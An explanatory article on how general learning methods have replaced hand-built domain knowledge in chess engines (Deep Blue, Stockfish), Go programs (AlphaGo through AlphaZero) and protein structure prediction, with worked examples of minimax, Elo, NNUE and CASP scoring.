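# Built-in domain knowledge and general scaling in chess, Go and protein structure prediction

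## Built-in knowledge, general methods and general systems

Computer programs play chess and Go better than any person, and other programs predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins more accurately than any scientist could without them. Programmers built a great deal of expert knowledge into the earlier programs by hand. For example, grandmasters helped decide which features of a chess position matter, and programmers turned their advice into numbers. Later programs learn much of that knowledge from data or practice games, using far more computing.

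People disagree about how far this replacement can go, and two terms help clarify the disagreement. *Built-in structure* is domain knowledge that designers put into a system so that the system doesn't have to learn it. A *general method* is a learning or search procedure that works in many domains with little change.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) frames most of the debate. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error), looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin.

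The reason is that the price of computing has fallen exponentially for decades. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computing after ten. A researcher with a fixed computer has few ways to improve a program except to add knowledge, but as computing gets cheaper, methods that can use more of it overtake those that can't. Sutton names two kinds of method that seem able to use any amount of computing: search, which uses it to examine possibilities, and learning, which uses it to extract patterns from experience.

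Sutton also concedes that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, a point that people who cite the essay tend to omit. Progress from adding such knowledge levels off later, he writes. He argues that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle but do in practice, because time spent on one is not spent on the other and because hand-built knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

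The essay's evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and some of it fits the thesis imperfectly. The essay presents Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a triumph of search, but Deep Blue also scored positions with hand-made features. In vision, Sutton grants that modern networks keep convolution (explained below) and certain invariances, which are built-in structure, yet he advises against building in symmetries. If the thesis is read as a ban on all built-in knowledge, its own examples contradict it. It makes more sense as a claim that the hand-built share of systems shrinks over time and that systems improve as a result. The weakness of this version is that a defender can say any surviving hand-built part just hasn't been replaced yet.

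Some readers took Sutton's essay to mean that scale is all anyone needs. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) argues that scale is necessary but cannot by itself explain recent progress. This is a fair objection to the claim that scale is enough, but it does little to weaken Sutton's thesis, because he wants researchers to look for better general learning algorithms.

### How a program searches and how a network learns

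A game program looks ahead by building a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for each legal move and each reply. The full tree for chess is far too big to search, so the program stops at some depth and applies an *evaluation function*, which scores a position without playing it out. Minimax then carries the scores back to the root, assuming that each side picks its best move.

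Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth +3 and −5 to White, and the replies to B lead to positions worth 0 and +1. Black would choose the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth −5 and B is worth 0. White therefore plays B, even though the best outcome, +3, is only possible after A. *Alpha-beta* search reaches the same answer with less work. If the program has already examined B and then finds the reply to A worth −5, it can reject A without examining the other reply, which could not raise A's value above −5.

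Alan Turing proposed this pairing of search and evaluation for chess in 1952, and Deep Blue still used it (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2026). It worked badly in Go. *Monte Carlo tree search*, introduced in 2006, does not require a program to try every move. It samples moves, extends the lines that look promising and judges each move by the average result of the lines that follow it. AlphaZero, a 2017 program from the AI company DeepMind that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), guides this kind of search with a neural network.

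A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Numbers describing the input pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, calculates a *loss* that measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. "Learning" here means only repeating this process millions of times.

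Designers still have to decide which numbers in a network can affect which others. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every point on a grid, so it can recognize a pattern of stones learned in one corner of a Go board in the other corners too. The paper that introduced AlphaZero, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), points out that this suits Go well but chess less well, because pawns move only forward and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

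A *transformer* works on a list of items, such as the words of a sentence, the squares of a board or the amino acids of a protein, and has no built-in preference for neighbours. It holds a vector (a row of numbers) for each item. In its central operation, *attention*, the network computes three more vectors for each item, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one item's query with the keys of all the items, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and updates the item using the weighted average of all the values. Which items exchange information thus depends on their content and on what the network has learned, whereas a convolution fixes this in advance. Attention takes a lot of computation on long lists, because a list of *n* items has *n*² pairs of query and key.

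### Where designers put knowledge

*Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of ways to combine prior knowledge with learning, identifies four places where that knowledge can be added: the training data, the choice of model, the learning algorithm and the final output. Describing game programs and protein predictors requires a more detailed list.

- **Input features.** A program can receive the bare board, or facts that someone decided to compute from it, such as how many squares a piece can reach.
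- **Evaluation.** People choose what makes a position good and how much each factor weighs. The chess program Stockfish, in its 2016 version, added up terms for material, pawn structure, king safety and much else.
- **Search.** Hand-written rules tell the program where to look further (after a check, say) and where to stop. Stored opening moves and solved endgames spare it the search altogether.
- **Network design.** The wiring of a network favours some patterns over others, as convolution favours local ones.
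- **Symmetry.** A Go position keeps its meaning under rotation and reflection, so one position yields eight training examples. A molecule is the same molecule whichever way it faces, and designers can write that into the network as *equivariance*: rotate the input, and the output rotates with it.
- **Loss.** Besides rewarding correct answers, the loss can penalise results that experts know to be impossible, such as two atoms in the same place.
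- **Training data.** Records of expert games carry human knowledge into a program that contains no rule about good play.
- **Output.** A last step can remove what the rules forbid. AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero.

Every system needs at least one item on this list. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) explains this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that without some assumption about where the data come from, no learning algorithm beats all others across all possible tasks. The practical question is which assumptions a designer must supply and which a network can learn with a reasonable amount of data and computation.

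### Proteins and the CASP contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines which other molecules fit against it, and so what the protein does in a cell. Many drugs work by lodging in a pocket on a protein's surface, so drug designers want to know where the pockets are. The order of the amino acids is cheap to read, but measuring the shape requires X-ray crystallography, electron microscopy of frozen samples or nuclear magnetic resonance, and can take years. Researchers in structure prediction try to compute the shape from the order.

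Protein structure prediction has had a blind test since 1994. Every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) collects proteins whose structures laboratories are about to solve and releases only the sequences. Research groups submit predicted structures before the measurements exist, so they cannot tune their methods to the answers. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures. In the 2024 round, over 100 groups submitted more than 120,000 predicted structures for more than 150 targets, according to the organisers' own account (CASP, 2026).

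CASP's organisers date the main advances by round. In 2018, predictors got the overall fold of most proteins right for the first time. In 2020, when DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, many predictions rivalled experiment in accuracy. In 2022, the big gain was in predicting complexes, where several chains bind together. The 2024 results suggested a plateau, but averages from different rounds are not directly comparable because the organisers now seek out difficult proteins. In the call for targets for the 2026 round, their rule of thumb was that a protein AlphaFold 3 models well is probably too easy.

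### Scoring a predicted structure

Four scores are common in the literature. Distances are given in ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring amino acids in a chain are about 3.8 Å apart.

**GDT_TS** (global distance test) is the average of four percentages, the shares of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their measured positions when the predicted structure is laid over the measured one. If 40% fall within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and all within 8 Å, the score is 70.

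**TM-score** (template modeling score) replaces the four cut-offs with a smooth curve:

TM = (1/L) · Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

Here L is the length of the protein, dᵢ is the error at amino acid i, and d₀ is a distance that grows with L so that long and short proteins get comparable scores. The scorer uses the overlay that gives the highest value. A perfect match scores 1, unrelated proteins usually score below 0.2, and a score above 0.5 means the two structures have roughly the same fold.

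Both scores have the defect that they drop when a prediction gets two rigid halves of a protein right but the angle of the hinge between them wrong, because no single overlay fits both halves. **LDDT** (local distance difference test) does not use overlays. It takes pairs of atoms that are close together in the measured structure, normally within 15 Å, and checks whether the prediction preserves each distance to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The score is the average share of distances preserved across the four tolerances.

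For protein complexes, the main interest is the interface, where two chains meet. **DockQ** combines three quantities into a score between 0 and 1: the share of true contacts that the prediction recovers, the error at the interface, and the displacement of one partner when the other is held in place. By convention, a model is acceptable from 0.23 and high-quality from 0.80. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) use such a threshold to define a good interface, and convert AlphaFold's own confidence scores into probabilities that an interface meets it.

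### Elo, and what "superhuman" means

Game players have a simpler measure. The *Elo* scale assigns each player a rating, and only differences between ratings carry meaning. A player rated D points above the opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and E comes to 1/1.56, or 0.64. AlphaZero's first match against Stockfish happens to match that figure: 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses make 64 points from 100 games. A lead of 100 points sounds modest for a match without a single defeat, and Silver and colleagues do note that the many draws in top-level chess compress the scale.

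In chess and Go, "superhuman" can have a definite meaning, either a rating above the best human's or a match victory over that player. Whether a program qualifies also depends on how much computation it uses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates the strength of an AlphaZero replica that examines 800 simulated lines per move. One method of linking its results to human ratings gives it 3,813 points, just below the top player's 3,845, while another places it only among the top 300 or so humans. With 16,000 simulations per move, the same trained network gains about 1,040 points.

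Protein structure prediction offers no such match, because nobody predicts structures by eye. Nevertheless, a scale reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists AlphaFold with AlphaZero and Stockfish among systems that outperform 100% of humans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the criterion as predicting structures more accurately than the most capable scientists. That comparison is uninformative when the scientists' best tool is AlphaFold itself. Comparison with laboratory measurements is more demanding, and the results vary by task. Many predictions for single proteins agree well with experiment, but before its 2026 round CASP still described antibodies bound to their targets as "a major failure area for current deep learning methods".

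### A general method need not produce a general system

Sutton's thesis is about methods, but many people also take it to claim that a *general system*, one trained system competent at many different tasks, will beat *task-specific systems*, each suited to a single task or a narrow family of tasks. AlphaZero shows how the first claim can be true while the second is false.

Silver and colleagues used one algorithm and one network architecture for chess, shogi and Go, with almost identical settings, but trained a separate network for each game from random weights. Each network was therefore specialised for one game, although the method was general. The chess network learned only from 44 million practice games of chess. Its input is 119 layers of 8-by-8 squares, so it cannot take in a Go position, which the Go network receives as 17 layers of 19-by-19 points. The chess network assigns probabilities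 to 4,672 conceivable moves, and the Go network chooses among 362.

The claim that general methods win is easily confused with the claim that general systems win. A 2026 Econlib essay on Sutton cites both AlphaZero and the language model GPT-3 as evidence for his thesis. Both are evidence that general methods win, but only GPT-3 is a general system. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more careful, and excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold from its definition of superintelligence because each excels in a single domain.

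The evidence on the second claim is recent and mixed. Rezaee reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including proteins, and found that language models had not generally replaced specialised architectures. Researchers who started from plain text kept adding specialised parts back in, such as symbols that encode a protein's shape. The review has a single author, who did the screening alone, and it dates from August 2026, before a burst of results that autumn.

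OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported in November that the company's general models had designed proteins, with laboratory evidence of binding for five targets. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) had twelve general coding agents predict structures from the 2024 CASP round and barred them from using other neural networks. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to databases of known sequences and structures, and 24.1 without. With the databases, the agents scored near AlphaFold 3 on proteins with a close relative of known structure. When a search found no such relative, they averaged less than half of AlphaFold 3's score.

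Specialised systems also did well in the CASP round of 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories with a framework that runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among their outputs. Their information came from the supercomputer centre, which is not a neutral source.

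Researchers now disagree about whether the general models have learned something about proteins or are repeating what they have read. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, argues that they are repeating it. The results in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) complicate that view. Fable 5.2 predicted the next amino acid in little-studied proteins better than every open specialised model in the test. The latest Claude models also did so on 56 proteins first published after their training ended, none with a close earlier relative, which verbatim recall cannot explain. But predicting the next amino acid is much easier than predicting a fold, and Tu traces the skill to large-scale training on protein sequences, the same kind of data the specialised models learn from.

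## Chess evaluation: from Deep Blue's hand-set scores to trained networks

In chess programs, learned knowledge has replaced hand-built knowledge most completely in the evaluation function. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with thousands of scoring rules that people had written and weighted. The volunteers who maintain Stockfish, a free chess program, removed its last such rules in 2023, and it now scores positions with a small neural network.

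### How Deep Blue scored a position

Deep Blue's evaluation function essentially scored a position by adding up the values of the patterns it recognised on the board. The paper *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes about 8,000 of these patterns, each with its own value. The simplest were a particular piece on a particular square. Others combined several facts, such as a piece that is open to capture and also pinned, meaning it can't move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it.

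The example below shows the arithmetic. The features resemble Deep Blue's, but the weights are illustrative. Contributions are in hundredths of a pawn, and positive numbers favour White.

| Feature | Difference in White's favour | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns | −1 | 100 | −100 |
| Pair of bishops | +1 | 40 | +40 |
| Rook on a file without pawns | +1 | 30 | +30 |
| Isolated pawns (Black has one more) | +1 | 15 | +15 |
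| Gaps in the king's pawn shelter (Black has two more) | +2 | 40 | +80 |
| **Total** | | | **+65** |

White is a pawn behind but has the higher score, mainly because Black's king is exposed. Suppose the players exchange queens and most of the other pieces, and the other features stay the same. Few attackers remain, so the exposed king matters much less. If its weight falls to a tenth, it contributes 8 instead of 80 and the total drops to −7. With fixed weights, the program would still score the position in White's favor.

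Deep Blue gave features of a position either static values, which it set once at the start of each search, or dynamic values, which it rescaled during the search using a table indexed by the pieces still on the board. King safety, pawn weaknesses and passed pawns (those that no enemy pawn can stop) had dynamic values. As a result, Deep Blue tended to trade pieces when its own king was less safe than its opponent's.

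A separate program also adjusted the starting values to suit the position on the board before every search. Running it again deeper in the tree would have taken too long, so some static values were out of date once the search had passed an exchange of queens, a flaw that Campbell and colleagues acknowledge.

In all, the evaluation had 8,150 adjustable parameters. The table for rooks shows how much chess could go into a few of them. For every file (column) of the board, the chip looked up a value using five facts:

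- whether an enemy pawn stood on the file (2 possibilities)
- how firmly the opponent blocked it (4)
- whether one of the player's own pawns stood on it (2)
- how many of the player's rooks were not stuck behind their own pawns (3)
- how close the file was to the centre (4)

That makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 entries for each side. Each entry held a basic value and two multipliers, which determined how much a rook near the enemy king added to the king-safety score. One multiplier applied when the players had castled on the same side, the other when on opposite sides. In a further exception, a rook behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn got about half the value of an open file, because the pawn might soon leave the file. Campbell and colleagues write that this detail was critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

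### Who set the weights, and why they went into chips

People created or tuned the large majority of Deep Blue's evaluation features and weights by hand. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team spent most of its time before the 1997 rematch on evaluation, increasing the number of features from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Some of the new features fixed specific faults seen in the games against Kasparov or in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

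Two automated tools helped the Deep Blue team tune its evaluation function. The first varied the weights of selected features step by step to find the best settings. If a weight never settled, the feature probably needed more context, and the team examined it by hand. The team rebuilt the rook table and parts of the king-safety evaluation this way. The second tool applied comparison training, which learns weights from experts' preferences, to the pawns that shelter the king. The hand-set weights proved systematically too low, so the team raised them before the 1997 match. Campbell and colleagues report some evidence that play improved.

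In an ordinary chess program, every new evaluation feature takes time to compute, so the program examines fewer positions and may play worse. Deep Blue's chips got around this trade-off by computing many features at once in a fixed time, so a feature that fitted into the design slowed the search little or not at all. Hsu (1999), who designed the chips, estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on a single position.

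Deep Blue had 480 of these chips, each able to search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together they could in theory have searched about a billion positions a second, but it is hard to keep hundreds of chips doing useful work at once. Campbell and colleagues measured an average of 126 million positions a second in the match's longer searches.

Each Deep Blue chip first computed a fast evaluation in one clock cycle, based mostly on the pieces and their squares. A slow evaluation took 11 cycles and covered subtler features such as pawn structure and control of squares. The chip skipped the slow evaluation if the fast score was too far outside the range that could affect the choice of move. In realistic searches, only about 15% of positions needed the slow evaluation.

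Hsu put chess knowledge ahead of speed in designing Deep Blue's chips. Kasparov and Deep Blue were level after four games of their 1996 match, but Kasparov then found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two games easily. Hsu concluded that the next chip should hold as much chess knowledge as possible, with weights that software could change. The team changed weights between games in the 1997 match.

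But nobody could add a feature to a finished chip. The hardware of an earlier machine, Deep Thought 2, could not detect bishops on opposite-coloured squares, which make a draw much more likely. Its builders added the feature in software, which slowed the machine and caused errors where the hardware and software interacted.

### Was Deep Blue a win for search?

Sutton attributes Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov to "massive, deep search" and contrasts it with the work of researchers who relied on human understanding of chess. Michael Nielsen replied in notes on Sutton's essay that Deep Blue was also a triumph of expert knowledge, and so a hybrid of the two approaches. His main example is the rule about rooks behind pawns that can capture.

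The builders' account supports Nielsen's view. Campbell and colleagues call the search capacity, the uneven search and the complex evaluation all critical. The search also contained chess knowledge, because it looked further ahead after forcing moves and had special rules for some of them, such as the advance of a passed pawn. An average three-minute search covered every line to a depth of about 12 plies (a ply is one move by one player) and followed some forcing lines to around 40. Grandmasters also prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and a database of 700,000 games made Deep Blue more likely to choose moves that strong players had played.

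During testing in early 1997, a hardware bug slowed a single Deep Blue chip to about the search speed of the fastest commercial chess program on a PC, but the chip still won all ten games against two leading commercial programs. Its advantage can't have been speed, though some of it may have come from better search rather than better evaluation. Hsu warned against reading much into the margin, because the chips kept exploiting the same positional weaknesses in their opponents.

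Sutton's reading is stronger if "search" is contrasted with the early programs that tried to imitate human thinking, because Deep Blue clearly belongs with the machines that calculated. The causes of its improvement after 1996 also can't be separated, because the team more than doubled the number of chips while rebuilding the evaluation. But Sutton's account leaves out the evaluation, which was the part of the machine its builders worked on most before they won.

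Nielsen also complains that when Sutton says general methods "ultimately" win, he could mean in five years or in a hundred. Nielsen guesses, though he says he has no evidence, that a program built like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. If so, hand-built knowledge was the right choice for anyone who wanted to beat Kasparov that year.

### Logistello learned its weights in the same year

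Three months after Kasparov's defeat, the Othello program Logistello beat the human world champion, Takeshi Murakami, six games to none. In Othello, players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over the opposing discs they enclose. *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000) describes how Buro's program won the match on an ordinary PC. It searched 160,000 positions a second, roughly an eight-hundredth of Deep Blue's average.

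Logistello's evaluation was also a weighted sum, but a computer found the weights. In the general form of Buro's model, the score of a position p is

e(p) = g(w₁c₁(p) + w₂c₂(p) + … + wₙcₙ(p)).

Each cᵢ(p) is 1 if a particular arrangement of discs is on the board and 0 if it isn't. Each wᵢ is the weight of that arrangement, and g is an increasing function that can level off for very one-sided positions. Training used several million positions from games the program had played against itself. Each position pⱼ had a target rⱼ, either its true value or an approximation. The computer chose the weights that minimized the total squared error, Σ(rⱼ − e(pⱼ))².

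This gave about 1.2 million weights, far more than anyone could set by hand. For example, a three-by-three corner of the board has nine squares that can each be white, black or empty, giving 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. The program looked up the weight for the arrangement on the board and added it to the total. Compared with an earlier version that used a simpler statistical method, the new weights improved play about as much as searching two plies deeper or using a computer ten times as fast.

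Buro still chose the groups of squares (lines, edges and corners) himself, after many experiments to balance accuracy against speed. He also built in symmetry by giving mirror-image arrangements the same weight. He thought this division of labour made sense because people are good at spotting which features are fundamental, while computers are better at combining and weighting them.

Buro was somewhat surprised that leading game programs had relied on hand-set weights for so long, since Arthur Samuel had proposed a way to tune them automatically in the 1950s. But Logistello's method suits chess less well. A chess square can be empty or hold any of twelve kinds of piece, so a three-by-three block has up to 13⁹ arrangements, more than ten billion. A table with a separate weight for each would be enormous, and most of the arrangements would never occur in training.

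### Stockfish's small, fast network

Stockfish's programmers wrote its evaluation by hand until 2020, but they had much better testing than Deep Blue's builders. Experts still invented the terms, while Fishtest, a testing system that runs on volunteers' computers, played thousands of games to check whether each change helped. The Stockfish project estimated that version 11, the last release before the switch to a network, was 150 Elo stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero two years earlier. Programs could still improve with hand-written evaluation, although an unknown part of that gain came from better search.

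Shogi programmers designed the *efficiently updatable neural network*, or NNUE, that replaced Stockfish's hand-written evaluation. It is small enough to run on an ordinary processor during alpha-beta search. Stockfish's developers added it to their main code on 6 August 2020. In the first test in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the version with the network won 24,193 games against the version with the hand-written evaluation, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, a lead of about 93 Elo. A second test, with more time and eight processor threads, gave a lead of 89 Elo.

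Stockfish played better with the network even though the network was slower. The chess site Lichess found that its computers took as long to search 2.25 million positions with the network as 4 million with the old evaluation. The network's scores were apparently so much better that they outweighed the loss of almost half the search speed.

cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) explains the design. The input is a long list of yes-or-no facts, each of which combines the square of a king with the kind and square of one other piece. An example is "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on f4". There are 64 king squares, ten kinds of other piece and 64 squares for that piece to stand on, or 40,960 combinations. Some spare slots bring the list to 41,024. At most 30 of these facts can be true at once, because a board has at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

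Every input has 256 weights, about 10.5 million in all. The first layer adds up the weights of the inputs that are true, which gives 256 numbers. It does this twice, once relative to each player's king. Three more layers, with about 17,500 weights in total, then turn the resulting 512 numbers into a score.

Nearly all the weights are in the first layer, and that layer rarely has to be computed from scratch. Suppose White moves a knight from g1 to f3. Relative to each king, one input switches off and another switches on, so the program can update the old sum v:

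v(new) = v(old) − w(knight on g1) + w(knight on f3).

When a piece other than the king moves, the program subtracts one row of 256 numbers and adds another, instead of adding up as many as thirty rows. A capture subtracts one more row. Only a king move takes much more work, because it changes all the inputs tied to that king, and the program has to add up the rows for that half again. Positions in a search tree usually differ from their neighbours by one move, so this shortcut applies almost everywhere.

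Its inventors built some structure into this design, making the value of a piece depend on where the kings are and arranging the first layer to suit the way a search moves through positions. But they did not hand-code anything about pins, passed pawns or the value of a bishop.

The network learned those things indirectly. The developers trained it on millions of positions already scored by a search of moderate depth, so it learned to predict roughly what score a search would give, without searching. In 2020 those searches presumably used the old evaluation, so human chess knowledge would still have reached the network through its training data. The network could nevertheless outperform the old evaluation, because its training scores already included several moves of looking ahead.

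### Removing the hand-written code

At first Stockfish used both the old evaluation and the network. The old one was less accurate but faster, so it still scored positions in which one side was far ahead in material. The developers otherwise left it unchanged, hoping that it might lead to further inputs for the network or ideas for the search. When they deleted it, they wrote that this hope "did not materialize" (their note is reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*). The deleted code made up roughly 25% of the program.

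In three matches of 100,000 games each, the version without the old evaluation was 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo weaker, with margins of error of about 1 Elo. It lost 676 more games than it won in the first match.

Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* documentation also describes the hand-written evaluation as about 250 Elo weaker than the network. That figure compares a program using only the old evaluation with one using the network, which would score about 81% by the Elo formula. The loss of 2 points measures the old code's small remaining contribution in the few positions where it was still used. The 250-point gap had been about 90 points in August 2020, so most of it arose after the switch, as the developers improved the network and left the old code alone.

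Published dates for the removal conflict. The same documentation gives August 2023, while Chessprogramming Wiki's *Stockfish* credits version 16, which came out on 30 June 2023. But *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) preserves the change's timestamp of 11 July 2023, after version 16 was released. The first release without hand-written evaluation was therefore version 16.1, in 2024, as the Stockfish team's release announcement confirms.

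Version 16.1 also introduced a second, smaller network for easily decided positions, a job much like the last one the hand-written evaluation had done. A score of +1 used to mean an advantage worth one pawn. Network scores follow material less closely, so the Stockfish developers now define +1 as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent.

### Hand-designed inputs return

The latest release is Stockfish 19, which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026. It uses a single network again, as the Stockfish team removed the small network because it had scored some positions poorly.

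Meanwhile, Stockfish's developers have begun to give the main network more chess knowledge. In November 2025 they added *threat inputs*, which describe pairs of pieces and their squares and help the network recognise which pieces are under threat. The idea came from another program, PlentyChess, according to its release notes in *New engine releases & news H1 2026*, and spread to several top programs. The first Stockfish release with threat inputs was version 18, in January 2026. Version 19 dropped the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns.

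Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo over its predecessor, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44. Those figures cover every change in each release, including changes to the search and training, so they don't measure how much the new inputs contributed.

Deep Blue also had features for threatened pieces, but people set their values by hand. Stockfish's developers decided only to include threats in the network's input, and training determines what they are worth. A network could in principle work out threats from the positions of the pieces, but Stockfish's has less than a microsecond for each position, and a bigger one would slow the search. Supplying the threats directly probably takes less computation. Hsu faced a similar trade-off between knowledge and speed, and dealt with it by building chips.

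Stockfish remains at the top of computer chess and won its 19th Top Chess Engine Championship title in 2026, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Its search is still largely hand-designed, but its training data now depend on a much more general method, self-play. The developers train its network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela, like AlphaZero, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Its networks are too large for Stockfish's kind of search, so Stockfish uses a small network trained to approximate their evaluations.

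## Self-play learning: from AlphaGo to AlphaZero and MuZero

The self-play method that Leela adopted from AlphaZero originated in Go. Programmers never managed to write a good evaluation function for Go by hand, and looking ahead is harder than in chess because a player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess. Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind published four programs that play Go, each with less built-in knowledge than the one before.

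| Did the designers supply it? | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hand-made features | Yes | No | No | No |
| Go's symmetries | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Game rules inside the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### AlphaGo started from human games

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained AlphaGo in three stages. They first trained a convolutional network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. On positions held back from training, the network predicted the human move 57.0% of the time when its input included the stones, the recent moves and extra features the programmers had chosen to compute, and 55.7% of the time with only the stones and recent moves. The hand-made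 features added 1.3 percentage points, but small gains in accuracy led to large gains in playing strength.

In the second stage, a copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. Training made its moves more likely if it won the game and less likely if it lost. The copy then beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

The third stage produced a separate *value network*, which predicts the winner from a position. Trained on human games, the network memorised them, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. Its error was 0.19 on the training set and 0.37 on new positions. The team instead generated 30 million positions by self-play, each from a different game, and the two errors became almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. Self-play therefore first helped by supplying more data, while the program still depended on human games for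 its moves.

During a game, AlphaGo ran a Monte Carlo tree search and scored each new position using both the value network's prediction and the result of a *rollout*, in which it quickly played the game to the end, choosing moves with the help of small hand-made patterns. The pattern-based player matched the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it needed 2 microseconds per move instead of the policy network's 3 milliseconds. The version that weighted the two scores equally won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one.

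Human data also kept an advantage over self-play in choosing which moves the search examined. The search did better with the network that imitated people than with the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues presume that people pick a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had trained the other network to concentrate on a single best one.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

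### AlphaGo Zero did without them

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and learned only from self-play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also reduced the input to the current board position, the seven positions before it, and whose turn it was. They used a single network to produce both the move probabilities and the value, and removed rollouts.

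After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It ran on 4 tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks), while its opponent used 48.

That score doesn't measure how much AlphaGo Zero gained from dropping human games, because the team had also changed the network. They tested the network separately by training four designs on the same set of games. A *residual* network, in which each block of layers adds its result to its input, gained more than 600 Elo over the old design. Merging the two networks into one gained about another 600. The residual design came from image recognition, and neither change relied on knowledge of Go.

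DeepMind also trained a network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human moves. It correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained version within the first 24 hours of self-play training.

This comparison is a little unfair as a test of human data, since the network trained on human games never went on to play against itself. AlphaGo Master learned from human games and then from self-play. It used AlphaGo Zero's network design and training algorithm but kept the handmade features and rollouts. In January 2017 it won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11, so human knowledge was clearly not necessary to reach Master's level. It is harder to say whether that knowledge held Master back,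 and the match can't separate the effects of the human games, the features and the rollouts.

AlphaGo Zero learned many standard corner sequences on its own and later favored some new ones. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned to handle them only late in its training.

### How the training loop works

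AlphaZero took over AlphaGo Zero's training loop with few changes. A network with weights θ receives a position s and returns two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win). Training repeats the following steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move, it runs a tree search of 800 *simulations*, each of which follows one line of play from the current position to a new position.
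2. The search produces its own list of move probabilities, π. A move that took up 70% of the simulations gets a probability of 0.7.
3. The program picks a move at random according to π, and continues until the game ends. The rules give the result, z.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that p comes closer to π, and v closer to z, in positions from recent games.
5. The program uses the adjusted network in its next games.

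The network starts with random weights, so its first moves are random. But some simulations reach the end of a game, where the rules determine the correct score, and every finished game provides a true result. The search also looks ahead, so its move probabilities π usually favour better moves than the network's own probabilities p. Once the network has learned to predict π, it can choose some of those better moves without searching, and the next search starts from better estimates.

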